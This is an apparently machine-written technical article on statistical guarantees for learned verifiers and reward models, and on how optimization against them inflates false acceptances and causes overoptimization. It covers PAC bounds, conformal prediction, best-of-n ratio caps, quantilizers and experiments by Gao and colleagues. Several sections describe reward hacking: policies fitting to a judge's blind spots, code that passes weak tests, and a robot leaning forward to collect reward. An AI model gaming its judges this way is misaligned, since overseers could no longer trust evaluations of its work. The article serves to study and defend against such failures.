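# Statistical guarantees for learned judges when outputs are optimized to pass them

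## What an error guarantee on a learned judge promises, and for which inputs

A learned judge is a trained model that accepts, rejects or scores the outputs of another model. Developers use judges to rank chatbots and to supply the training signal in reinforcement learning. A judge that gives a pass-or-fail verdict is called a verifier. A reward model gives a numerical score and is usually trained on pairs of outputs that people have compared. Judges cost far less than human experts, but they make mistakes. False acceptance, where the judge passes a wrong output, matters most here.

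Statisticians and learning theorists have several ways to put an upper bound on a judge's error rate. These bounds hold under mild assumptions, one of which is that the outputs the judge scores in use come from the same distribution as those in its training or test data. A model that optimizes against the judge breaks this assumption. It shifts toward outputs the judge scores highly, including wrong ones that the judge passes, so the error rate before the shift may be a poor guide to the rate after it.

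The running example is a verifier for school or competition mathematics. A language model writes a solution to a problem, and the verifier reads both and returns pass or fail. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting with a verifier that checks the reasoning step by step and points to the first fault, but a single verdict on the whole solution is enough for most purposes. The model that writes the solutions is called the policy. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution, for each problem, over the solutions the model might write. The reference policy is the one whose solutions the developers used to train or test the verifier, before anyone optimized against the verifier.

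### Learning a verifier from labelled solutions

The oldest guarantee belongs to a framework that began with Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, and that later took the name PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". Let D be the distribution of problems and solutions that the reference policy produces, and let H be a finite collection of candidate verifiers from which training selects one. Suppose that some candidate in H is perfect, an assumption known as the realizable case. Training looks at m labelled solutions from D and returns any candidate that marks all of them correctly. A sample of size

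m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

is then enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the returned verifier errs on at most a share ε of solutions from D.

Balcan and colleagues prove this for their verifiers as follows. A candidate is bad if its error rate on D exceeds ε. A bad candidate marks a single random solution correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all m solutions correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad candidates, so the probability that at least one of them marks all m solutions correctly is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

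ε is the share of new solutions from D that the verifier will mark wrongly, and δ is the chance that the training sample was so unrepresentative that a bad candidate fit it. With a million candidates, an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%, the formula gives 1,682 labelled solutions. Cutting δ to 0.1% raises the number only to 2,073, because δ is inside a logarithm, whereas halving ε doubles the number of solutions needed.

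The error rate ε counts both false acceptances and rejections of good solutions. If a tenth of the solutions in D are wrong, a verifier with an overall error rate of 1% could accept a tenth of the wrong ones.

Many useful classes of verifier are infinite, so ln|H| has no meaning for them. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces it. It measures how flexible a class is by the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For a class of VC dimension d, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) gives the necessary and sufficient sample size as of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case. When no candidate is perfect, the most one can ask for is a verifier nearly as good as the best in the class, and the ε in the denominator becomes ε². For an ε of 1%, that makes the sample about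 a hundred times larger.

The bound still holds for the verifiers that people actually train, but it has no practical use at their size. A network with a billion 32-bit parameters belongs to a class of 2^(32 billion) candidates, so ln|H| is about 22 billion, and at an ε of 1% the formula requires over two trillion labelled solutions. Developers therefore train the verifier however they like and test it afterwards.

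### Testing a finished verifier

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 wrong solutions from the reference policy, none of them used in training, and the verifier rejects every one. Its true false-acceptance rate p may still be above zero. If the solutions are independent draws, the verifier rejects all 1,000 with probability (1 − p)^1000. The developer can rule out values of p for which this probability is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.299%, so the rate is at most about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For m test cases without an error, *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) gives the general bound as 1 − exp(−(1/m) ln(1/δ)), which is close to 3/m when δ is 5%. If the verifier had accepted one of the 1,000 wrong solutions, the bound would have been about 0.47%.

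The bound no longer depends on the size of H. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) restates the version for any number of errors, which it credits to John Langford. The bound holds for any distribution and any classifier, including a network with a billion parameters, but the verifier must be fixed before the test. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes how this was done for a proof verifier that combines eight separate reviews of each proof. The verifier's developers froze the prompts, the rule for combining reviews, the model outputs and the sampling procedure before they looked at any human label.

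The confidence level describes the procedure, meaning that at least 95% of the test sets the developer might have drawn would have produced a ceiling above p. Small ceilings require many labeled examples. To certify a rate of one in a million this way, the developer would have to find and label three million wrong solutions, and the verifier would have to reject them all.

Papers also define the false-acceptance rate differently. Here it is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier passes. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision* it is the share of passed solutions that are wrong, which depends on the policy as well as the verifier. For example, a verifier might pass every correct solution and 0.3% of the wrong ones. If half of the policy's solutions are correct, about 0.3% of those that pass are wrong. Now suppose the same verifier is used on problems so hard that only 1% of solutions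 are correct. Out of 10,000 solutions, the 100 correct ones pass along with about 30 wrong ones, so nearly a quarter of the passed solutions are wrong.

### Split conformal prediction

Most verifiers compute a number before they return a verdict, such as a probability that the solution is correct. These numbers can be badly off. Split conformal prediction converts them into sets of verdicts that contain the right verdict at a rate the user chooses. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure. The user chooses an error level α and sets aside n labelled solutions as calibration data. Each of these solutions gets a score for how wrong the verifier was about it, such as one minus the probability that the verifier gave to the true verdict. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest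 score, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new solution, the procedure outputs every verdict whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration points and a target of 90% coverage, (99 + 1) × 0.9 is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every verdict that the verifier gives a probability of at least 0.30. When the verifier gives a solution an 85% probability of being correct, the set is {pass}. When it gives 60%, the set is {pass, fail}, and a person has to review the solution.

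The threshold is the 90th-lowest of the 99 old scores because this gives 90% coverage. If nothing sets the new solution apart from the old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of having a rank of 90 or lower, which puts it at or below the threshold. Ties can only raise that chance. This argument assumes nothing about the verifier or about mathematics, so even a useless verifier reaches 90% coverage, though its sets mostly contain both verdicts.

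This argument depends on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines examples as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. If an examiner pulls 100 scripts at random from a pile of 300, the draws are dependent, since each script can come up only once, but every order is equally likely, so the rank argument holds. It fails if someone picked the hundredth script because the verifier gave it a high score.

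The 90% is an average over easy and hard problems. If nine tenths of the problems are easy, a verifier that covers 95% of solutions to the easy problems and 45% of solutions to the hard ones meets the target exactly. Angelopoulos and Bates note that their basic recipe tends to fall short of the target on hard groups and exceed it on easy ones. The method also works for judges that give numerical ratings. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts conformal intervals around a language model's ratings of texts, without retraining the model.

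### A language-model judge with a stated error rate

Someone who acts only on a judge's confident verdicts wants to know the error rate among those verdicts, which coverage over all inputs does not give. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) builds a judge for this purpose. An ordinary language model reads a user's request with two replies and predicts which reply people preferred. It does this twice, with the order of the replies swapped the second time, because language models often favour a reply for its position. The method averages the two probabilities, and the judge abstains when the average is too close to one half.

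The method uses a tally over the calibration data to decide when a comparison is too close to judge. At a given threshold, each correct judgment the judge would make lowers the tally by α, the target error level, and each wrong one raises it by 1 − α. The method picks the most permissive threshold at which the tally is −1 or lower. This margin of 1 covers the most that the next comparison could add. At α = 0.10, offsetting one wrong judgment takes nine correct ones, and the margin takes ten more. If the calibration and test comparisons are exchangeable, the theorem in *SCOPE* guarantees that the error rate among accepted judgments is at most α.

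At α = 0.10, Llama-3.1-70B judged 58.3% of the pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, and disagreed with the human choice in 9.9% of the pairs it judged. When it had to judge every pair, it disagreed on 19.8%. Weaker judges can judge fewer pairs under the same guarantee, and Qwen2.5-7B judged only 24.6% of those in another benchmark, MT-Bench. The method in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had earlier guaranteed over 80% agreement with people on a subset of Chatbot Arena while judging almost 80% of it, by starting with cheap models and passing doubtful cases to stronger ones.

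The figures from *SCOPE* are averages over 1,000 random splits of one pool of 2,000 pairs into calibration and test halves. Splitting at random makes the two halves exchangeable by construction. The experiments therefore confirm that the procedure does what the theorem requires, but they don't show how it would perform on comparisons from a new source. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this, and list "strategic model behaviors" among what may weaken the guarantee.

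### Average error and soundness

Every guarantee so far concerns a random draw. The PAC bound uses one probability over the training sample and another over the new solution. The held-out test uses a probability over the 1,000 wrong solutions, and conformal prediction uses a single probability over the calibration data and the new solution together. Even with a false acceptance rate of at most 0.3%, there can still be a vast number of wrong solutions that would pass, as long as the reference policy rarely writes them.

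Computer scientists who study proof systems require a stronger guarantee. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier when the statement is true. Soundness, in the definition that *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses, means that for every false statement and every prover, however much computing power it has, the verifier accepts with at most a small stated probability. That probability is only over the verifier's own coin flips, which happen after the adversary has chosen a false statement.

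A classic check on matrix multiplication tests a claim that the product of matrices A and B is C. The verifier draws a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if they agree. For every wrong C, even one chosen to fool the verifier, the two disagree with probability at least one half. Twenty independent repetitions therefore bring the chance of a false acceptance below one in a million. Repetition doesn't reduce the error of a learned verifier that returns the same verdict each time, because a wrong solution that passes once will pass every time.

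Developers measure a model's accuracy on average over a distribution, which gives no assurance about any particular input. In *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) instead train models to prove their answers to a sound verification algorithm. The trained model's success rate is still an average, but soundness ensures that any model has at most a small probability of getting a wrong answer accepted, whatever the input. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) classifies earlier guarantees by whether they bound false acceptance for every prover strategy or average error over a distribution of tasks. The mathematics verifier's guarantee bounds average error over the reference policy's distribution.

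### How far optimization moves the policy

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The selected output follows a different distribution from the individual draws, so best-of-n is a new policy. Reinforcement learning against the judge produces another.

The likelihood ratio of an output is its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. A ratio of 50 means the optimized policy produces that output fifty times as often as the reference policy does. Under best-of-n, no ratio can exceed n, which puts some limit on the error after selection. Conformal methods for shifted inputs use the same ratio to reweight their calibration data.

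The KL divergence is the average of the ratios' natural logarithms under the optimized policy, measured in nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n from its reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. Researchers had long treated this upper bound as the exact value. If the reference policy has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

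KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the ratio is large for some outputs. Suppose the verifier passes a wrong solution that the reference policy writes once in a billion attempts. An optimized policy writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference policy. The ratio for this solution is ten million, but the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats, less than the formula gives for best-of-2. At least 1% of the optimized policy's outputs are false acceptances, which exceeds the test's ceiling of 0.3%, even though that ceiling was correct for the reference policy.

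### Two kinds of adaptivity

A guarantee can fail when someone chooses inputs to pass a fixed judge. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, the verifier tells a reasoning model that step i of its solution is faulty, and the model replaces the step and tries again until a solution passes. They call the simple PAC guarantee "not secure against adaptive use" because repeated queries give the verifier many chances to err, and because the revised solutions may no longer resemble anything in the training distribution. The verifier itself does not change during this process, so its error rate on D stays the same.

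The guarantee can also fail when someone uses the same test set to choose the judge, even if the inputs are exactly what the theorem assumes. Suppose a developer tries twenty verifiers on the same 1,000 wrong solutions and keeps one that rejects them all. A verifier whose true false-acceptance rate is 0.3% has a 5% chance of rejecting all 1,000. If all twenty have that rate and make unrelated mistakes, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. The 95% ceiling the developer then reports is not valid, because it doesn't account for picking the best of twenty.

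If the list of verifiers is fixed in advance, dividing the 5% by twenty corrects the problem and raises the ceiling from 0.3% to 0.6%. The ln|H| term in the PAC bound is the same kind of correction, since training also picks one candidate from many by their results on one sample. The problem also arises in judges with formal guarantees. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge of factual answers that searches the web when it is unsure. The paper proves its error bound for a fixed pair of confidence thresholds, one used before the search and one after. But the procedure tries many pairs on one calibration set and picks the one that lets the judge answer most often, so the paper also reports a conservative variant that divides the allowed failure probability by the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs and no observed errors, that correction makes the ceiling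 about four times as high.

If a test set has been reused too often, the developer can replace it with fresh data from the reference policy. The developer labels another 1,000 wrong solutions and tests the chosen verifier on them once, which makes the 0.3% figure valid for that policy. The new data does not help with solutions that a policy has fitted to the verifier, because it comes from the old distribution. Labelling solutions from the optimized policy would measure its current rate of false acceptance, but the measurement would hold only until the next round of training changed the policy.

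## Repeated sampling against a pass-or-fail verifier

A developer who draws many solutions to each problem and submits one that passes can multiply the verifier's errors. Let ε be the share of all the reference policy's outputs that are false acceptances. If half of the policy's solutions are wrong and the verifier passes 0.2% of the wrong ones, ε is 0.001. A single draw avoids a false acceptance with probability 1 − ε, and n independent draws all avoid one with probability (1 − ε)^n. The chance that the n draws contain at least one is therefore

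1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ nε.

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their individual chances. For ε = 0.001, the left side is 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000.

A false acceptance does harm only if the developer submits it. If most of the accepted solutions are correct, one picked at random will usually be correct. But a judge that also scores solutions may give its highest scores to the wrong solutions it accepts, and best-of-n then picks one whenever the draws include one. The formula covers this worst case, so it holds for every way of choosing among the draws.

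### A cap on the likelihood ratio

Best-of-n can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produced it. By the union bound, the chance of this is at most n times the output's probability under the reference policy. The likelihood ratio of best-of-n to the reference policy therefore never exceeds n, however the judge scores outputs. When no two outputs have the same score and each is very improbable, the ratio is n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of reference outputs that score lower. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works through an example of this form. With n = 100, the ratio is close to 100 for the highest-scoring outputs, 37 at the 99th percentile and practically zero at the median.

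A cap on the ratio bounds every kind of error at once. Let P be the reference policy and Q the optimized one, and suppose Q(y) ≤ B·P(y) for every output y. Adding this up over all the outputs in a set E gives

Q(E) ≤ B·P(E).

If E is the set of false acceptances, optimization multiplies their probability by at most B. Using this bound requires knowing how probable false acceptances were before optimization, but not which outputs they are. In the earlier example, a verifier that rejected all 1,000 wrong solutions in a test had a false-acceptance rate of at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Under best-of-10, the rate is therefore at most 3%, with the same confidence, provided the problems come from the same source as those in the test. For best-of-334, the bound exceeds 100%, so the test no longer guarantees anything.

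Jessica Taylor used the same bound as a safety rule in a 2016 workshop paper. Taylor was concerned that an agent maximizing an imperfect utility function would find harmful actions that score highly on it. Taylor instead proposed a q-quantilizer, which ranks actions by utility and picks at random from the top share q of some base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this bound to harms that the utility function leaves out. Picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times.

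Conversely, any policy that keeps its expected cost within 1/q times the base cost for every cost function must obey the ratio cap. If it exceeded the cap on some action, a cost function that is zero on every other action would break the limit. A policy maximizes expected utility under that cap by giving the highest-ranked actions 1/q times their base probability and never taking the others, which is what a quantilizer does. Best-of-n has the same cap as a 1/n-quantilizer, but when n is large it picks from the top 1/n of outputs only about 63% of the time.

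The guarantee requires a judge that errs in only one direction. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorem for a score that never understates true value and overstates it by k on average over the base distribution. The true value of a q-quantilizer is then at least its average score minus k/q. If the score can also understate true value, a modest average error may include enormous overstatements offset by understatements elsewhere. A quantilizer can select the overstated actions without the understated ones, so it has no guarantee unless understatement is limited.

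Carey also trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated games with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward when its real task was to travel. Reinforcement learning got high rewards but poor true performance in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, quantilizing at 1% did clearly better in the robot game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, one of which was the only game that met the theorem's conditions. The trained agents only approximated true quantilizers, so they could fall short of the bound.

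The cap also grows quickly when selection is repeated. If a developer picks the best of 8 candidates at each step of a solution, the cap on the ratio is 64 after two steps and more than one billion after ten. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

### Ratio caps, chi-squared and KL divergence

Developers rarely know the largest likelihood ratio of a policy they have trained. They usually report its KL divergence, which gives a weaker guarantee because it is an average. We can see how much weaker by comparing three limits on how far the optimized policy may move, for an error set E with probability 0.001 under the reference policy.

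If the likelihood ratio is at most 148, the rule above gives Q(E) ≤ 148 × 0.001, or 15%.

A bound on chi-squared divergence instead limits the second moment of the ratio, M, which is the average of its square under the reference policy. The divergence equals M − 1. Q(E) is the average, under the reference policy, of the ratio multiplied by an indicator that is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Q(E) ≤ √(M·P(E)). With M = 148 and P(E) = 0.001, this bound is √0.148, or 38%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact maximum, P(E) + √(P(E)(1 − P(E))(M − 1)), which is also 38% here.

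For KL divergence, sort the outputs into two groups, those in E and the rest. Ignoring the differences within each group can only lower the divergence. Writing x for Q(E) and p for P(E), a limit of 5 nats therefore implies

x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≤ 5.

Solving this for p = 0.001 gives x of about 80%, which a policy can reach by making every output in E about 800 times as probable and scaling the rest down evenly. A simpler bound, x ≤ (5 + ln 2)/ln(1/p), gives 82%.

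The three limits are comparable because ln 148 is almost exactly 5. Any policy with a ratio of at most 148 also has a second moment of at most 148, and any policy with such a second moment has a KL divergence of at most 5 nats. The ratio limit is therefore the strictest and the KL limit is the loosest. The gap between the limits widens for rarer errors.

| Limit on the optimized policy | Most it allows if P(E) is 0.001 | Most it allows if P(E) is one in a million |
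|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio at most 148 | 15% | 0.015% |
| Second moment of the ratio at most 148 | 38% | 1.2% |
| KL divergence at most 5 nats | 80% | 41% |

Making the verifier's errors a thousand times rarer lowers the ratio bound by a factor of a thousand, but it only halves the KL bound, which depends on the logarithm of the error rate. A developer who knows only a trained policy's KL divergence therefore gains little from a much better test of the verifier.

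The true worst-case error is known for best-of-148. With ε = 0.001, it is 14%, close to the 15% from the ratio cap.

The two averages give looser limits. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the second moment for best-of-n by n²/(2n − 1), which is 74 here and gives a limit of 27%. The KL formula given earlier comes to 4.0 nats, which gives a limit of 67%.

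### Submitting a random accepted solution

These bounds take no account of how well the verifier recognizes correct solutions. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, adds this. The developer draws N solutions to a problem and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier rejects them all, the developer submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Let p be the probability that a single solution is correct. The true positive rate τ is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate f is the share of wrong ones that it accepts. A draw is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The probability of submitting a correct solution is then

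S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The factor in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one draw, and a/s is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The formula multiplies the two because the developer chooses among the accepted solutions at random, so the chosen one is correct with probability a/s however many the verifier accepts. The formula assumes that the draws are independent for a given problem.

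As N grows, S rises toward a/s but never exceeds it. This limit is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.01. If 10% of the draws on a problem are correct, a is 0.09 and s is 0.099, so 91% of accepted answers are correct. If only 0.1% of the draws are correct, a is 0.0009 and s is 0.01089, so 8% of accepted answers are correct.

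This ceiling is hard to notice with few draws. Iyengar compares the verifier with an ideal one that has the same τ but never accepts a wrong solution, and proves that their success rates differ by at most N·f(1 − p). The two can lead to different submissions only if the real verifier accepts a wrong solution among the N draws. The chance of this on one draw is f(1 − p), the same quantity as ε above. On the harder problem, 10 draws succeed 0.86% of the time with the real verifier and 0.90% with the ideal one. The rates are 5.5% and 8.6% at 100 draws, and 8.3% and 59% at 1,000.

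On that problem, 92% of submitted answers are wrong at every budget, and more draws only make the developer abstain less often. Over a mixture of problems, extra draws also lower the share of submissions that are correct. Suppose half the problems are like the easier one and half are like the harder one. With one draw per problem, 83% of accepted solutions are right, because nearly all of them come from the easier problems. With 1,000 draws, the developer submits an answer to nearly every problem and is right half the time.

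For 90% of accepted answers to be right at τ = 0.9, f must be at most about a tenth of p. On the harder problem, that means a false positive rate of one in 10,000. By the calculation for finished verifiers, certifying this rate requires testing the verifier on about 30,000 wrong solutions and having it reject all of them.

The ratio bound gives the same ceiling. Drawing until the verifier accepts something multiplies the probability of every output it accepts by 1/s, or 92 on the harder problem. False acceptances had probability 0.00999, and multiplying this by 92 gives the 92% error rate, so the bound holds with equality here. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that this procedure needs 1/s draws on average and violates any limit below 1/s on the second moment. They propose a sampler that stays within such a limit by sometimes accepting solutions that the verifier rejects.

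Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would also keep the likelihood ratio within 1/s if it reached its exact optimum, which raises the probability of every accepted output by the same factor. Actual training may not reach that optimum. A policy that always writes the same wrong but accepted solution passes the verifier every time, and its likelihood ratio can be far larger than 1/s.

### Experiments with unit tests and language-model judges

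Programmers check code with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. These tests are pass-or-fail verifiers, though not learned ones, and researchers saw the ceiling early when using them. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem, warned that unit tests can pass wrong programs and fail correct ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) then measured the effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, using each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as the truth. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

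Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For many of these models, the share of passing solutions that were correct was below the share of problems GPT-4o solved in one attempt, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues also charged a penalty for each wrong program submitted. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free. They found that extra attempts raised the share of false positives because easy tasks were solved early and mostly hard ones remained, as in the mixture above. This share rose much more slowly for some model families, and the best number of attempts for those families was higher when the penalty was low.

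Iyengar's experiments reuse public samples from these studies and others, covering code, mathematics, science questions and software repairs. For competition programming, Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against both the public tests, which served as the verifier, and the full tests. The formula, fitted to a small labelled sample, predicted success at up to 8,192 draws with an average error of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for a power law fitted to the same data. The gap was much wider with a simulated verifier that accepted 10% of wrong answers on average: the formula's error was 1.9 points and the power law's was 7.6. The ceiling mattered less with the public tests because they accepted no wrong programs on most problems and many on a few.

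The false positive rate also depended on which model wrote the solutions. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' passing solutions are wrong more often, because the false positive rate is a share of the wrong programs, not of the passing ones. GPT-4o wrote few wrong programs, but they were hard to catch, probably because they failed only on unusual inputs. A false positive rate measured on one model's output can therefore be twenty times too low for another's, even if neither model has trained against the tests. Iyengar recommends measuring the rate again whenever the generator changes.

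Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one randomly chosen verdict from eight language-model judges with the majority vote of nine verdicts. A majority vote lowers the ceiling exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Voting raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, and success barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, and voting raised success by 4.8 points at 64 draws.

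Iyengar used the formula to build a planner that decides how many solutions to draw, from which models, and how much checking to do. In every setting, some version of the planner came within about 0.8 points of the best possible choice, while each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. The accompanying theorem guarantees far less than these results show. For the competition programs, it allows 60 points for sampling error alone, while the actual loss was 0.6. The theorem also requires that the labelled problems come from the same population as the later ones. The formula ignores near-duplicate solutions, so its estimates could be biased at large N.

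When there are many attempts, wrongly rejecting a correct solution does far less damage than accepting a wrong one. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems, using a related model's past results to find the solvable ones. With a perfect verifier, this raised the share of problems solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. On sets where 1% to 9% of attempts were correct, a verifier that rejected 20% of correct answers barely reduced the gain. One that accepted 2% of wrong answers cut the gain by about 40%, and one that accepted 5% nearly eliminated it. Attempts on a problem stop once the verifier accepts an answer, and at a 5% false positive rate, it has a 56% chance of accepting a wrong answer to an unsolvable problem within 16 attempts.

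False rejections do matter when there is only one attempt. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Iyengar found that filtering one attempt per issue through a language-model verifier lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. The share fell because the verifier rejected correct repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them.

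## Measuring the decline: optimization against a learned reward model, 2022 and 2026

Extra draws bring the success rate closer to a ceiling when a pass-or-fail verifier checks them, but extra optimization against a reward model can make the outputs worse. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then optimized several policies against it to different degrees. Hired labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, until they liked the higher-scoring summaries less, a stage called overoptimization.

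Every point on such a curve requires new human labels, and labelling the training data alone had taken thousands of hours. To measure the curve in detail, researchers needed a source of judgments that took less human labour.

### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), also at OpenAI, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxies, which are smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored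 the outputs with the gold model.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic, and on this one the score later recovered, but the averages over many prompts were smooth enough to fit with simple formulas.

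Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the policy it started from. The square root is convenient because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Gold scores are on a scale where the starting policy averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1. For best-of-n, the average gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

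R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to the data. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes the loss that builds up later. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of optimization.

The score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the peak's location, as the maximum score.) The score returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the peak's distance and therefore four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with height β times that distance. The score returns to zero at e times the peak's distance.

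With made-up coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the average gold score peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to best-of-148. The peak score is 1, one standard deviation above the start. It is still 0.95 at n = 1,000 and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million draws per prompt. The decline is slow because each additional nat requires nearly three times as many draws.

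Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats by the upper bound given earlier. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats by the same bound, and the formula predicted the new scores well. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, and larger proxies did better because β was smaller. The peak is therefore predictable for a new proxy in the same setup, but fitting the coefficients requires gold scores for heavily optimized policies, which a developer who relies on human labels rarely has.

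The curve also appears in training methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, adjusts the policy to fit human comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies with DPO and two related methods and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the data do not determine the curve's form.

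### The KL penalty and the held-out test

Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by reducing the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, which discourages the policy from moving far. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, at a given KL divergence, this penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

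KL divergence did not work as a common scale for different methods either. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to reach the point where it began to fall. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

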